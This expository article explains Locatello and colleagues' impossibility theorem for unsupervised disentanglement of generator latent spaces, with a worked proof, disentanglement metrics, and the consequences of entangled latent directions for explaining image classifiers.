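# Unsupervised disentanglement of generator latent spaces: the impossibility theorem and its consequences for explaining classifiers

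## Generators, latent directions and disentanglement

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. All the codes it can take make up its latent space, where a small step usually makes a small change to the picture. Researchers use these spaces to explain image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories. They shift a code, see what changes in the picture, and check whether the classifier's score changes too. If the hair in a picture of a face gets longer and the score for "male" drops, the classifier appears to rely on hair length.

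That inference holds only if the shift changed the hair and nothing else. Researchers call a latent space disentangled when each coordinate, or each chosen direction, changes only one property of the image. Many generators learn from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that such images cannot guarantee a disentangled space without assumptions about both the model and the data.

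### Three types of generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code (strictly, a small cloud of likely codes), and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards faithful rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a simple bell-curve distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a plain autoencoder lacks this penalty, so random codes fed to its decoder mostly give meaningless pictures. The latent space lies at the narrow point between the two networks.

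In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a code of random numbers into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two networks train against each other. The latent space is the set of possible input codes, each typically about 512 numbers long. Schaerf (2024) notes in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* that this one code determines the image. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN family, also computes intermediate codes, so it has several latent spaces. Because a GAN has no encoder, a user who wants to edit an existing photograph must first find a code that reproduces it, often by training a separate encoder.

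During a diffusion model's training, a fixed procedure adds noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to remove it. The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing noise over many steps.

The latent space of a diffusion model is harder to locate. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, considers several candidates: the starting noise, the embedding of the text prompt, the compressed image that some models denoise in place of the pixels, and the network's internal layers, whose values change at every step. No single one determines the image. When Schaerf copied a layer's values from the generation of one image into that of another, some layers carried over the layout, others the content, and others the colours and surface detail.

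One common choice of latent space for a diffusion model is the "h-space", which *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines as the values in the network's narrowest layer across all denoising steps. In that paper's face model, the layer has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 values per step. Another option is to add an encoder and condition the denoising on its compact code, which gives the model a latent space closer to that of a VAE.

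### One face, two factors

A factor is one property in which the images vary. For example, portraits might differ in hair length and beard thickness. In a disentangled latent space, one coordinate might lengthen the hair without changing the beard, and another might thicken the beard without changing the hair. In an entangled space, increasing the first coordinate might both lengthen the hair and thin the beard. Both spaces can produce exactly the same portraits, so the portraits alone don't show which space they came from, and one has to change a coordinate and see how the portrait changes.

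A latent direction is any vector added to the code, and it can change many coordinates at once. So a space with entangled coordinates may still contain a direction that changes only the hair, though one would need a way to find it.

### Explaining a classifier in three steps

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, give a clear early example. They studied a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling. Their pictures came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. The procedure has the form of most latent-direction explanations:

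1. **Find a direction.** For an attribute such as heavy makeup, they took 800 codes of faces with it and 800 without, and used most of them to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction *d* is the vector at right angles to the dividing boundary, scaled to length one.
2. **Move images along it.** If the generator *G* turns the code *z* into a face, then *G*(*z* + λ*d*) is the same face with more of the attribute when λ is above zero and less of it when λ is below.
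3. **Record the score and name the change.** Writing *f* for the smile classifier, they averaged *f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*)) over many codes. A person looks at the faces before and after and says what is different.

Researchers can name a latent direction before or after they look at what it changes. Denton and colleagues took their names from the CelebA labels and then inspected the pictures, mainly to check that the mouths had not moved. In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) named the directions afterwards, as had StylEx, a GAN-based method from 2021. They trained a diffusion model with an added encoder and learned a set of directions without attribute labels. They then kept the directions that shifted the classifier's score most on average, and only then looked at what those directions did. For a classifier that sorts faces into "male" and "female", one direction shortened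 the hair and raised the "male" score, and another added lipstick and raised the "female" score.

The altered pictures are counterfactual images, which show what change to an image would alter the classifier's output. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) surveys many other ways to make them with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models, including methods that search for one altered version of a single picture. A latent-direction explanation is a broader claim about how moving along a named direction, such as "adding lipstick", changes the classifier's score over a whole sample of faces.

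For the report to be true, the direction must change only the attribute it is named after. This premise usually goes unstated, but Denton and colleagues did state it. They wrote that a large change in score could mean either that the classifier responds to the attribute or that the two sets of images differ in some other way that the classifier responds to.

Their own generator showed why the second possibility deserves attention. Moving along the makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. They had balanced the groups with and without makeup so that smiling faces, and faces labelled male, were equally common in both, but this precaution did not fully prevent such changes.

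That was a GAN from 2019, but the issue persists in newer generators. In 2025 Bourou and colleagues compared their method with an earlier diffusion-based one and found that the earlier method altered several attributes at once, while theirs mostly shortened the hair. Papers sometimes assume disentanglement in how they describe the latent space. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a tool that changes single channels of StyleGAN's internal codes and records how a classifier's output responds, and it calls the space where it makes these changes "the disentangled latent space".

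### Independence, control and names

Discussions of disentanglement often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One is whether the latent coordinates are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the rest. A GAN's coordinates can be independent by design, because each is a separate random draw from a bell curve. This doesn't guarantee disentanglement. The generator that Denton and colleagues trained took 128 such draws, and moving along its makeup direction still altered beards. A code can also be disentangled without being independent. Suppose that long hair and bare chins go together in a set of photographs. A code with one coordinate for hair and another for beard would be perfectly disentangled, but the two coordinates would be correlated over those photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) observed in *Isolating Sources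 of Disentanglement in VAEs* that many researchers nonetheless took independence as the natural starting point, though no strong evidence linked it to disentanglement.

Another property is control, which means that moving along a coordinate or direction changes only one factor. Explanations need control, but it is easy to confuse with a weaker property. Bourou and colleagues trained their directions to differ from one another, which does not force any of them to change only one thing. On microscope images of breast cancer cells, one of their directions both drew the nuclei together and dimmed the red channel, which marks a structural protein. Both changes may be effects of the drug on those cells, and a biologist might count them as one factor, but the images are not enough to establish this.

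The remaining question is whether a person can name the change. GANSpace, a 2020 method, finds the most important directions in a GAN's latent space without using labels, but their meaning isn't immediately obvious. A direction could control exactly one factor for which nobody has a word. A direction that changes several factors but gets a single name seems more dangerous for explanations, because people name changes easily. Someone who sees lipstick appear on a face will say "lipstick" whether or not the jaw also became narrower, so the name is weak evidence about what else changed.

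### How researchers score disentanglement

Many papers measure disentanglement with the DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) scores instead of judging it by eye. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed these scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. One starts with images whose factors are known, computes each image's code, and trains a simple predictor, or probe, to recover each factor from the code. The probe also yields each coordinate's importance for each factor, which is how much that coordinate contributes to predicting, for example, hair length or beard.

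Suppose that a code has three coordinates and the probe gives the importances below. Each factor's importances add up to 1.

| | Hair length | Beard | Weight | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| **Completeness** | 0.70 | 0.14 | | |

Disentanglement is scored row by row. Each row's two importances are rescaled to add up to 1, and their entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how evenly they are spread. The base of the logarithm is the number of factors, here 2, so the entropy is 0 if all the importance falls on one factor and 1 if it is spread equally. The score is 1 minus the entropy. Coordinate 2 has importances of 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. Their entropy is 0.72, so the score is 0.28. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of all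 the importance in the table, which gives 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 1.00, or about 0.59.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, using base-3 logarithms because there are three coordinates. Hair length is captured mostly by coordinate 1 and scores 0.70. Beard is spread across all three coordinates and scores 0.14, so the unweighted average is 0.42. Disentanglement matters more than completeness for an explanation that moves one coordinate at a time. Coordinate 3 affects only the beard, so moving it gives a clear explanation even though coordinate 2 also affects the beard.

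Informativeness is based on the probe's accuracy. Eastwood and Williams reported the prediction error, so lower was better. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, subtract it from 1, which makes 1 the best value of all three scores. They also point out that the scores can differ widely. If every coordinate is an equal mixture of all the factors, a linear probe can still unmix them perfectly, so the code scores 1 for informativeness and 0 for disentanglement. If a code has as many coordinates as there are factors and scores 1 on all three measures, it recovers the true factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, provided that the probe really ignores any coordinate with an importance of zero.

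Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Coordinate 1 scores only 0.53 even though nine-tenths of its importance is on hair, because entropy rises sharply when even a small share falls on other factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the score for this reason, giving an example that scores 0.6 although each coordinate reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly. The score also depends on the choice of probe. In Eastwood and Williams's 2018 experiments, the same VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, a predictor built from many decision trees.

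Researchers often use DCI alongside the mutual information gap of Chen and colleagues. For each factor, this metric takes the mutual information between the factor and its most informative coordinate, subtracts the value for the second most informative coordinate, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. It then averages the results over the factors.

Both measures remain in use, for instance on diffusion models in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026). But they are least reliable in conditions that are common in practice. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that both need roughly 500 samples or more to be trustworthy, and that both change with the correlation between the factors. When one factor depended on others, even a code that had recovered every factor perfectly received a reduced DCI disentanglement score.

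All such scores need factor labels. Eastwood and Williams had them because they rendered their 200,000 teapot images with a graphics program and set the teapot's angle and colour themselves. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes fitting the DCI probe on 10,000 labelled samples and testing it on 5,000 more. Photographs rarely come with comparable labels, and CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes leave out much of what varies in a face. The importance table has no column for an unlabelled factor, so a coordinate can score a perfect 1 even if it also changes that factor.

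## The impossibility theorem and its proof

The impossibility result is Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues' 2019 paper. It is a fact about probability and does not involve images or neural networks.

### The statement

Let *z* = (z₁, …, z_d) be a random vector with at least two coordinates. Assume that the coordinates are independent and that *z* has a probability density, which is then a product of one density per coordinate: p(*z*) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d). Under these assumptions there are infinitely many one-to-one maps *f*, each taking the set of possible codes onto itself, with two properties:

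1. P(*f*(*z*) ≤ *u*) = P(*z* ≤ *u*) for every *u*, where "≤" compares the two vectors coordinate by coordinate.
2. ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every *i* and *j*, at almost every code *u*.

By the first property, the remapped codes have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so the new coordinates are also independent of one another.

The second property is that every entry in the Jacobian of *f* is nonzero, except perhaps at a set of codes that has probability zero. The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A small change to any old coordinate therefore changes every new one. Locatello and colleagues call *z* and *f*(*z*) "completely entangled".

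If you repeatedly draw two numbers independently from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and plot each pair as a dot, the dots form a round cloud. Turning the cloud about its centre leaves it looking the same, but each dot's new horizontal position depends on both of its old coordinates. Pairs of uniform draws form a square instead, and turning a square moves its corners, so turning alone changes the distribution. The proof therefore reshapes the square into a round cloud, turns the cloud, and reshapes it back into a square.

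### The proof

Appendix A of the paper builds *f* in four steps.

1. **Percentiles.** Replace each coordinate by its percentile, gᵢ(*v*) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ). If the coordinate is hair length, hair longer than that of 84% of people becomes 0.84. The percentile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the draw came from, so *g*(*z*) is uniform in every coordinate.
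2. **Bell-curve values.** Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve, hᵢ(*v*) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ), where ψ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution function. A percentile of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. The result is *d* independent standard normal variables.
3. **Mixing.** Multiply by a matrix *A* that is orthogonal, meaning that *A*ᵀ*A* is the identity matrix *I*, and that has no zero entry. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing any length. The density of *d* independent standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud keeps its distribution.
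4. **The way back.** Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

In one line, *f*(*u*) = *g*⁻¹(*h*⁻¹(*A* *h*(*g*(*u*)))). Only step 3 mixes coordinates. The other steps stretch or squeeze each coordinate separately.

The proof still needs infinitely many suitable matrices. Locatello and colleagues get them from the Householder transformation *A* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, which reflects space across the hyperplane perpendicular to a vector *v* of length one. They choose any α between 0 and 0.5, set v₁ = √α, and set every other coordinate to √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). The diagonal entries of *A* are 1 − 2vᵢ² and the off-diagonal entries are −2vᵢvⱼ, none of which is zero for these values of α. Each α gives a different matrix and so a different *f*.

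(The printed proof gives the off-diagonal entries as −vᵢvⱼ, without the 2. The same slip recurs in the version of the proof that Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, included in a doctoral thesis. It does no harm to the argument, which only needs the entries to differ from zero, but anyone who computes with the printed entries will get a matrix that isn't orthogonal.)

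The chain rule then gives the second property. Each entry of the Jacobian has the form

∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ / tᵢ,

where sⱼ is the slope of steps 1 and 2 at the input uⱼ, and tᵢ is the slope of the same two steps at the output fᵢ(*u*). Both slopes are positive at almost every code. The entry is therefore non-zero, and it has the same sign as Aᵢⱼ.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and set α = 0.1. Then *v* = (√0.1, √0.9), or about (0.32, 0.95), and

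*A* = [[0.8, −0.6], [−0.6, −0.8]].

Each row has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the two rows are perpendicular, since −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With the misprinted entries, −0.3 would replace −0.6 and each row would have length only 0.85.

Now the first factor rises from 0.50 to 0.84 (more precisely 0.8413, the percentile one standard deviation above the mean), while the second stays at 0.50. Step 1 changes nothing because the factors are already uniform.

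| | Before | After raising the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original factors | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.50) |
| As bell-curve values | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Multiplied by *A* | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Back to percentiles | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.79, 0.27) |

Changing one factor changed both new coordinates. Raising only the second factor, also from 0.50 to 0.84, would have moved them to about (0.27, 0.21).

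The new coordinates are still uniform and independent. Of 10,000 random codes, about 2,500 have both original factors above 0.5, and about 2,500 have both new coordinates above 0.5. No code is in both groups, because raising either factor lowers the second new coordinate. The map therefore moves individual codes far from their original positions but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

The value of α determines how thoroughly the map mixes the factors. As α approaches 0, the matrix approaches one that only flips the second factor. As α approaches 0.5, it approaches one that swaps the two factors and flips both. Both limits would keep the factors separate, but every value between them mixes the factors. The mixing is most even at α ≈ 0.146, where all four entries have an absolute value of about 0.71.

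### Two generators, one set of pictures

For example, suppose a generator *G* makes portraits from two uniform factors, z₁, which sets hair length, and z₂, which sets beard thickness. A second generator *G*′ applies the inverse of *f* to its code and then runs *G*, so it makes the same portrait from *f*(*z*) that *G* makes from *z*. Since *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, the two generators produce the same distribution of portraits.

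Their latent spaces are very different, though. In the worked example, *f* is a reflection, so it is its own inverse. If the input to *G*′ changes from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.84, 0.50), *G*′ passes the code (0.79, 0.27) to *G*. The hair grows from the median to the 79th percentile, and the beard thins from the median to the 27th.

The argument doesn't require the factors to determine the picture completely. Write *x* for an image and *ẑ* for *f*(*z*). If some randomness remains once the factors are set, such as noise in the background, the probability of an image is an average over all codes, and the average is the same for both models:

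P(*x*) = ∫ p(*x* | *z*) p(*z*) d*z* = ∫ p(*x* | *ẑ*) p(*ẑ*) d*ẑ*.

Suppose a learning method receives only the portraits and returns a code that separates hair from beard perfectly. If *G* made the portraits, the method has succeeded. If *G*′ made them, the method returns the same code because the portraits are the same, but the true factors are the coordinates of *G*′, and every coordinate of the code mixes them. No method can be right in both cases. Requiring the learned coordinates to be independent doesn't help, because both sets of factors meet that requirement.

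Nothing in the distribution of the pictures marks hair length as more basic than the coordinates of *G*′. Hair length is itself a mixture when described in those coordinates. People see hair and beards as real properties of faces, and the coordinates of *G*′ as contrived mixtures, because they already know about faces. A preference for hair length has to come from something other than the distribution, such as labels or a learning method that favours simple maps.

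More unlabelled photographs would not help determine whether *G* or *G*′ made them. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of pictures, but *G* and *G*′ share that distribution, so even perfect knowledge of it would not distinguish them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised methods such as k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new example by the labels of the most similar known examples. With enough labelled data, and with the number of neighbours growing at a suitable rate, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach. More data helps in this case because the labels carry information about the right answer.

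### The older result on nonlinear mixtures

Statisticians knew the essential point long before image generators existed. It comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. In the standard example, several people talk at once in a room, several microphones each record a mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover each voice.

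If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, the task has a solution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a bell curve than any one of them is, so the combinations of recordings that look least like a bell curve are the single voices. Finding these combinations recovers the sources up to their order and scale, provided that no more than one source follows a bell curve. Two bell-curve sources form the round cloud described above, which looks the same however far it is turned. VAEs and GANs usually draw their codes from bell curves, so they have this older problem as well, as the same paper points out.

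*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that if a nonlinear mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many ways to split the data into independent components, and that these differ by more than order and scale. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) describes how to construct such components, using a method that goes back to work by the French mathematician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. The method produces the components one at a time. Each new component is the percentile of the next observed variable among the cases in which all the earlier components have the same values.

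The heights and weights of a large group of people can be described by a pair of independent variables in many ways. For example, let y₁ be a person's height percentile, and let y₂ be their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Whatever the height, y₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent, and together they determine the person's height and weight. Starting with the weight percentile and then taking the height percentile among people of that weight gives a different independent pair, and so does starting with some arbitrary combination of height and weight. Independence gives no reason to prefer any of these pairs, and there is no reason to think that any of them corresponds to whatever made the people tall or heavy.

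Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja therefore distinguish finding some independent components from finding the original sources. Solving one problem solves the other when the mixtures are weighted sums, but with general nonlinear mixtures, a method can find fully independent components that don't resemble the sources at all.

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that the 1999 paper also gives a way to turn any valid solution into a new one, by applying a map that leaves the distribution of the sources unchanged. The *f* in Theorem 1 is such a map. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) describe the same steps in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* and call it the "rotated-Gaussian" map.

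In the thesis, Locatello lists the differences between the 2019 theorem and the 1999 result. Mainly, the theorem shows explicitly that two equivalent models can be completely entangled, with every coordinate of one depending on every coordinate of the other. The 1999 result established that there are many solutions but did not show this. The remaining differences make the theorem fit image generators better. The ICA setting has as many observed variables as sources, and the sources determine the observations exactly. Theorem 1 concerns only the latent codes, so an image can have far more pixels than there are factors, and it can contain noise. The codes can also follow any distribution with independent coordinates and a density.

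*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* calls the theorem a slight variation on Darmois's construction, and Locatello and colleagues themselves wrote that it may not surprise readers who know the ICA literature. That seems fair as mathematics. But much of the disentanglement research at the time consisted of new VAE variants that were supposed to find the factors in unlabelled images, mostly by making the latent coordinates more independent. The theorem showed that independence could not be enough to do this.

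### What the theorem does and does not cover

The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent, but real factors often aren't. For example, long hair and bare chins tend to go together. Locatello and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect a similar result for dependent variables, and there is good reason to agree. Gresele and colleagues point out that Darmois's construction produces independent components even from dependent sources, and conclude that no fixed distribution over the codes, whether independent or not, is enough to identify the sources from independently drawn observations. One can turn dependent factors into independent uniform ones with Darmois's percentiles, apply a map like the one in the worked example, and then reverse the percentiles. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, including their dependence, and in general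 each one mixes the old ones.

The theorem requires the factors to have a density, so it doesn't cover factors that take only separate values, such as whether a person wears glasses. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes the factors in its own test images as discrete, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover those either. The difficulty remains for discrete factors, however. Suppose that two independent factors *a* and *b* each take the values 0 to 4 with equal probability. We can replace them with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, adding or subtracting 5 when a result falls outside that range. All 25 pairs remain equally likely, each new pair comes from exactly one old pair, and changing either old factor alone changes both new ones.

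More importantly, the theorem covers only unlabelled images drawn independently of one another. It does not apply when some images have labels, or when the images come in a known order, as in a video, or in pairs known to share a factor. Other theorems show that some kinds of extra information, or restrictions on the generator, are enough to recover the factors. Without these, the older result still stands. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that the general nonlinear model is never identifiable without extra structure.

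Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement without labels needs inductive biases in both the model and the data. An inductive bias is any assumption that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. A bias in the learning method alone, such as a preference for simple generators, makes the method choose between *G* and *G*′, but it may choose the wrong one. Structure in the data alone, such as a simple true generator, does not help a method that has no preference for simplicity. The method finds the right factors only if it favours the generator that actually produced the data.

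"Completely entangled" also means only that every entry of the Jacobian is non-zero, however small. With α = 0.0001 in two dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of *A* are only −0.02, and few people would notice the mixing in a picture. The family includes strong mixtures, which is all the impossibility argument needs, but the theorem doesn't establish how strong the mixing is in any actual generator.

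The theorem is also about coordinates, so a space whose coordinates are entangled can still have a direction that changes only one factor. For codes drawn from standard bell curves, the percentile steps cancel out and *f* is multiplication by *A*. With the matrix above, the direction (0.8, −0.6) in the space of *G*′ then changes only the hair, because multiplying it by *A* gives (1, 0). One cannot identify this direction from the pictures alone, for the same reason that one cannot identify the coordinates. Another map that preserves the bell curve turns each dot in the round cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. With such a map, there may be no straight direction that changes only the hair everywhere in the space.

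The theorem proves that entangled alternatives exist, but not how likely training is to reach one, so a given trained generator may still be disentangled. The network's architecture, its training penalty or some regularity in the photographs may lead training to a disentangled solution. Locatello and colleagues accept this possibility in their commentary. Whether it happens is an empirical question, and their 2019 paper follows the proof with a study of more than 12,000 trained models.

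## What an entangled direction does to an explanation

The theorem's consequences for explanations of classifiers follow from a short derivation, not from an experiment.

Return to the two portrait generators, and suppose now that hair length (z₁) and beard thickness (z₂) both follow a standard bell curve, so that one unit of either is one standard deviation. *G*′ then makes from the code *Az* the portrait that *G* makes from *z*, with *A* = [[0.8, −0.6], [−0.6, −0.8]] as before. Because *A* is its own inverse, a step along an axis of *G*′ changes the true factors by the matching column of *A*:

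- One step along the first axis changes them by (0.8, −0.6), so the hair gets longer and the beard thinner.
- One step along the second axis changes them by (−0.6, −0.8), so the hair gets shorter and the beard thinner.

Someone who named each axis after its larger change would call the first "longer hair" and the second "thinner beard".

Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled portraits aren't enough to tell which generator has the true factors as its axes. Querying the classifier doesn't help, because it gives a portrait the same score whichever generator made it. A researcher who trained *G*′ therefore has no reason to prefer the axes of *G*, yet the two sets of axes lead to different explanations. Each score in the table is a weighted sum of the factors, like one a classifier might compute before converting it into a probability.

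| Classifier's score | One more unit of hair | One more unit of beard | One step along the first axis of *G*′ | One step along the second axis of *G*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 3z₁ + 4z₂ | 3 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| z₁ + 4z₂ | 1 | 4 | −1.6 | −3.8 |

### False attribution

The classifier with the score 2z₁ uses only hair. An explanation would list one attribute with *G* but two with *G*′, because the steps in *G*′ change the score by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. Anyone who trusted the attribute names would conclude that a thinner beard lowers the score, although the classifier does not use beards.

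Other members of the theorem's family divide the effect differently. As α goes from 0 to 0.5, the first effect falls from 2 to 0 and the second from 0 to −2, but their squares always add up to 4 because *A* preserves lengths. The entangled axes give the classifier's overall sensitivity correctly but divide it arbitrarily between two attributes.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) trained a network to shift StyleGAN2 codes to change one of six attributes, and used the shifted faces to explain a classifier of attractiveness. Other attributes changed along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues saw this as realistic because attributes go together in faces, but their causal model treated the attributes as independent. They conceded that the method "does not effectively disentangle the effects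 between attributes".

They also tried the method on a simple classifier whose weights they knew. Maleness, moustache and baldness all had negative weights, and they found with the method that increasing any of them tended to change the classifier's label from attractive to unattractive. This is weak evidence that the method can separate the three attributes, because if the edit that adds a moustache also makes the face more male, the score will fall even if the moustache weight is zero.

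A more recent case involves ACE, a method that makes counterfactual images with a diffusion model. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that when ACE changed faces from "young" to "old", dark patches appeared on some women's chins. The paper calls the patches an artefact of the correlation between age and beards among the men in the data. That may be right, but the classifier could have learned the same correlation and be treating a beard as a sign of age. The patches would then be evidence about the classifier. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

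### Cancellation

The classifier with the score 3z₁ + 4z₂ uses both factors. Along the first axis of *G*′, the longer hair adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the thinner beard subtracts 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the score doesn't change. Along the second axis, the score falls by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The axis called "longer hair" therefore looks irrelevant, and the explanation attributes an effect of 5 to the beard, whose weight is only 4. A method that keeps only the directions with the largest effects, like that of Bourou and colleagues, would discard the first axis before anyone saw it.

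The effects cancel exactly only if the weights happen to be in the ratio 3 to 4. Partial cancellation is much more likely, and it can even reverse the sign of an effect. With the score z₁ + 4z₂, longer hair raises the score, but a step along the axis labeled "hair length" lowers it by 1.6.

Something like this probably happened in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used StyleGAN2 to lengthen the hair of generated faces and recorded how often classifiers got the gender wrong. Longer hair on men hardly changed the error rate. But the edit often gave the men beards too, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think the beards likely offset the effect of long hair.

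### Omission

If a generator never learned to generate earrings, no direction in its latent space can add them. Earrings therefore cannot appear in any explanation built on that generator, even if the classifier relies almost entirely on them. Disentanglement does not solve this problem, because the axes of *G* separate hair from beard perfectly but still leave out everything that *G* cannot generate.

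An explanation can also omit a factor because nobody has named it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an image as a function of a set of named concepts and a remainder of noise and unknown factors. Its explanations use only the named concepts, so what they can cover depends on how comprehensive that set is.

A partial check is to pass real photographs through the generator and compare the classifier's scores before and after. If the scores change, the generator has lost or altered something the classifier uses. The comparison doesn't show what was lost or altered, and it can't detect a factor that the generator draws but nobody has named.

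### Does an explanation need the true factors?

Every number in the table is correct. If the table lists an increase of 1.6 for a step along the first axis, the classifier does score the new portrait 1.6 higher, but it is a mistake to attribute the whole increase to longer hair. This suggests a good reply to the two-generator argument: an explanation doesn't need the true factors, only a correct description of what changed in the picture.

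O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) take a similar view in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. They train a VAE with two groups of coordinates and reward it when the first group has a large influence on the classifier's output. They aim to separate what matters to the classifier from what doesn't, without requiring each coordinate to match one meaningful factor. They prove that for a linear classifier and data whose variables are independent and standard normal, the best single direction is the classifier's weight vector, and the remaining coordinates are perpendicular to it.

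For the score 3z₁ + 4z₂, that direction is (0.6, 0.8). The score rises by 5 with each unit step along it and stays constant along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Apart from a sign, these two directions are the axes of *G*′. So the axes of *G*′ mislead someone who asks about hair, but they are ideal for someone who asks which combined change the classifier responds to. Someone still has to describe that change in words, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say their method needs better ways of telling people what each coordinate controls.

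*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to divide the effect correctly among individual concepts. It argues that if a method cannot recover known components, there is no indication that it will be reliable in practice. In the paper's example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. A direction that merged darkness with glowing shapes could describe the classifier accurately without showing a developer that the backgrounds are the problem.

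The reply can meet this demand if someone measures everything that changed. Suppose that people rate the portraits from *G*′ before and after each step, and that their ratings are accurate. Write *a* and *b* for the unknown weights of hair and beard. The two steps then give two equations:

0.8*a* − 0.6*b* = 0

−0.6*a* − 0.8*b* = −5

The first equation gives *b* = 4*a*/3. Substituting this into the second gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the classifier's actual weights. We didn't have to find *G* or disentangle anything, because the ratings supplied the information that the unlabelled portraits lacked. With more factors, we need at least as many directions as factors, and the directions must change the factors in sufficiently different proportions.

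Some methods now describe the changes this way. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, pair each counterfactual image with scores for how much various descriptors of the image changed. The scores require a separate data set of descriptors, so the description can only be as complete as that data set.

An unmeasured factor can make the calculation wrong. Suppose the classifier also responds to earring size, with a weight of 2, and the first step enlarges the earrings by 0.5 without anyone recording it. The first equation now has 1 on the right-hand side, and the solution becomes 3.8 for hair and 3.4 for beard. The two equations in two unknowns still fit perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of the error.

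Extra directions may expose the error, because the equations will usually contradict one another. But if earrings grow by half a unit with every unit of hair along every direction, all the equations agree on weights of 4 and 4, and adding more directions will not reveal that a quarter of the apparent effect of hair comes from earrings. A missing factor is harmless if its changes are unrelated to those of the measured factors, but generators often learn from photographs in which attributes are correlated.

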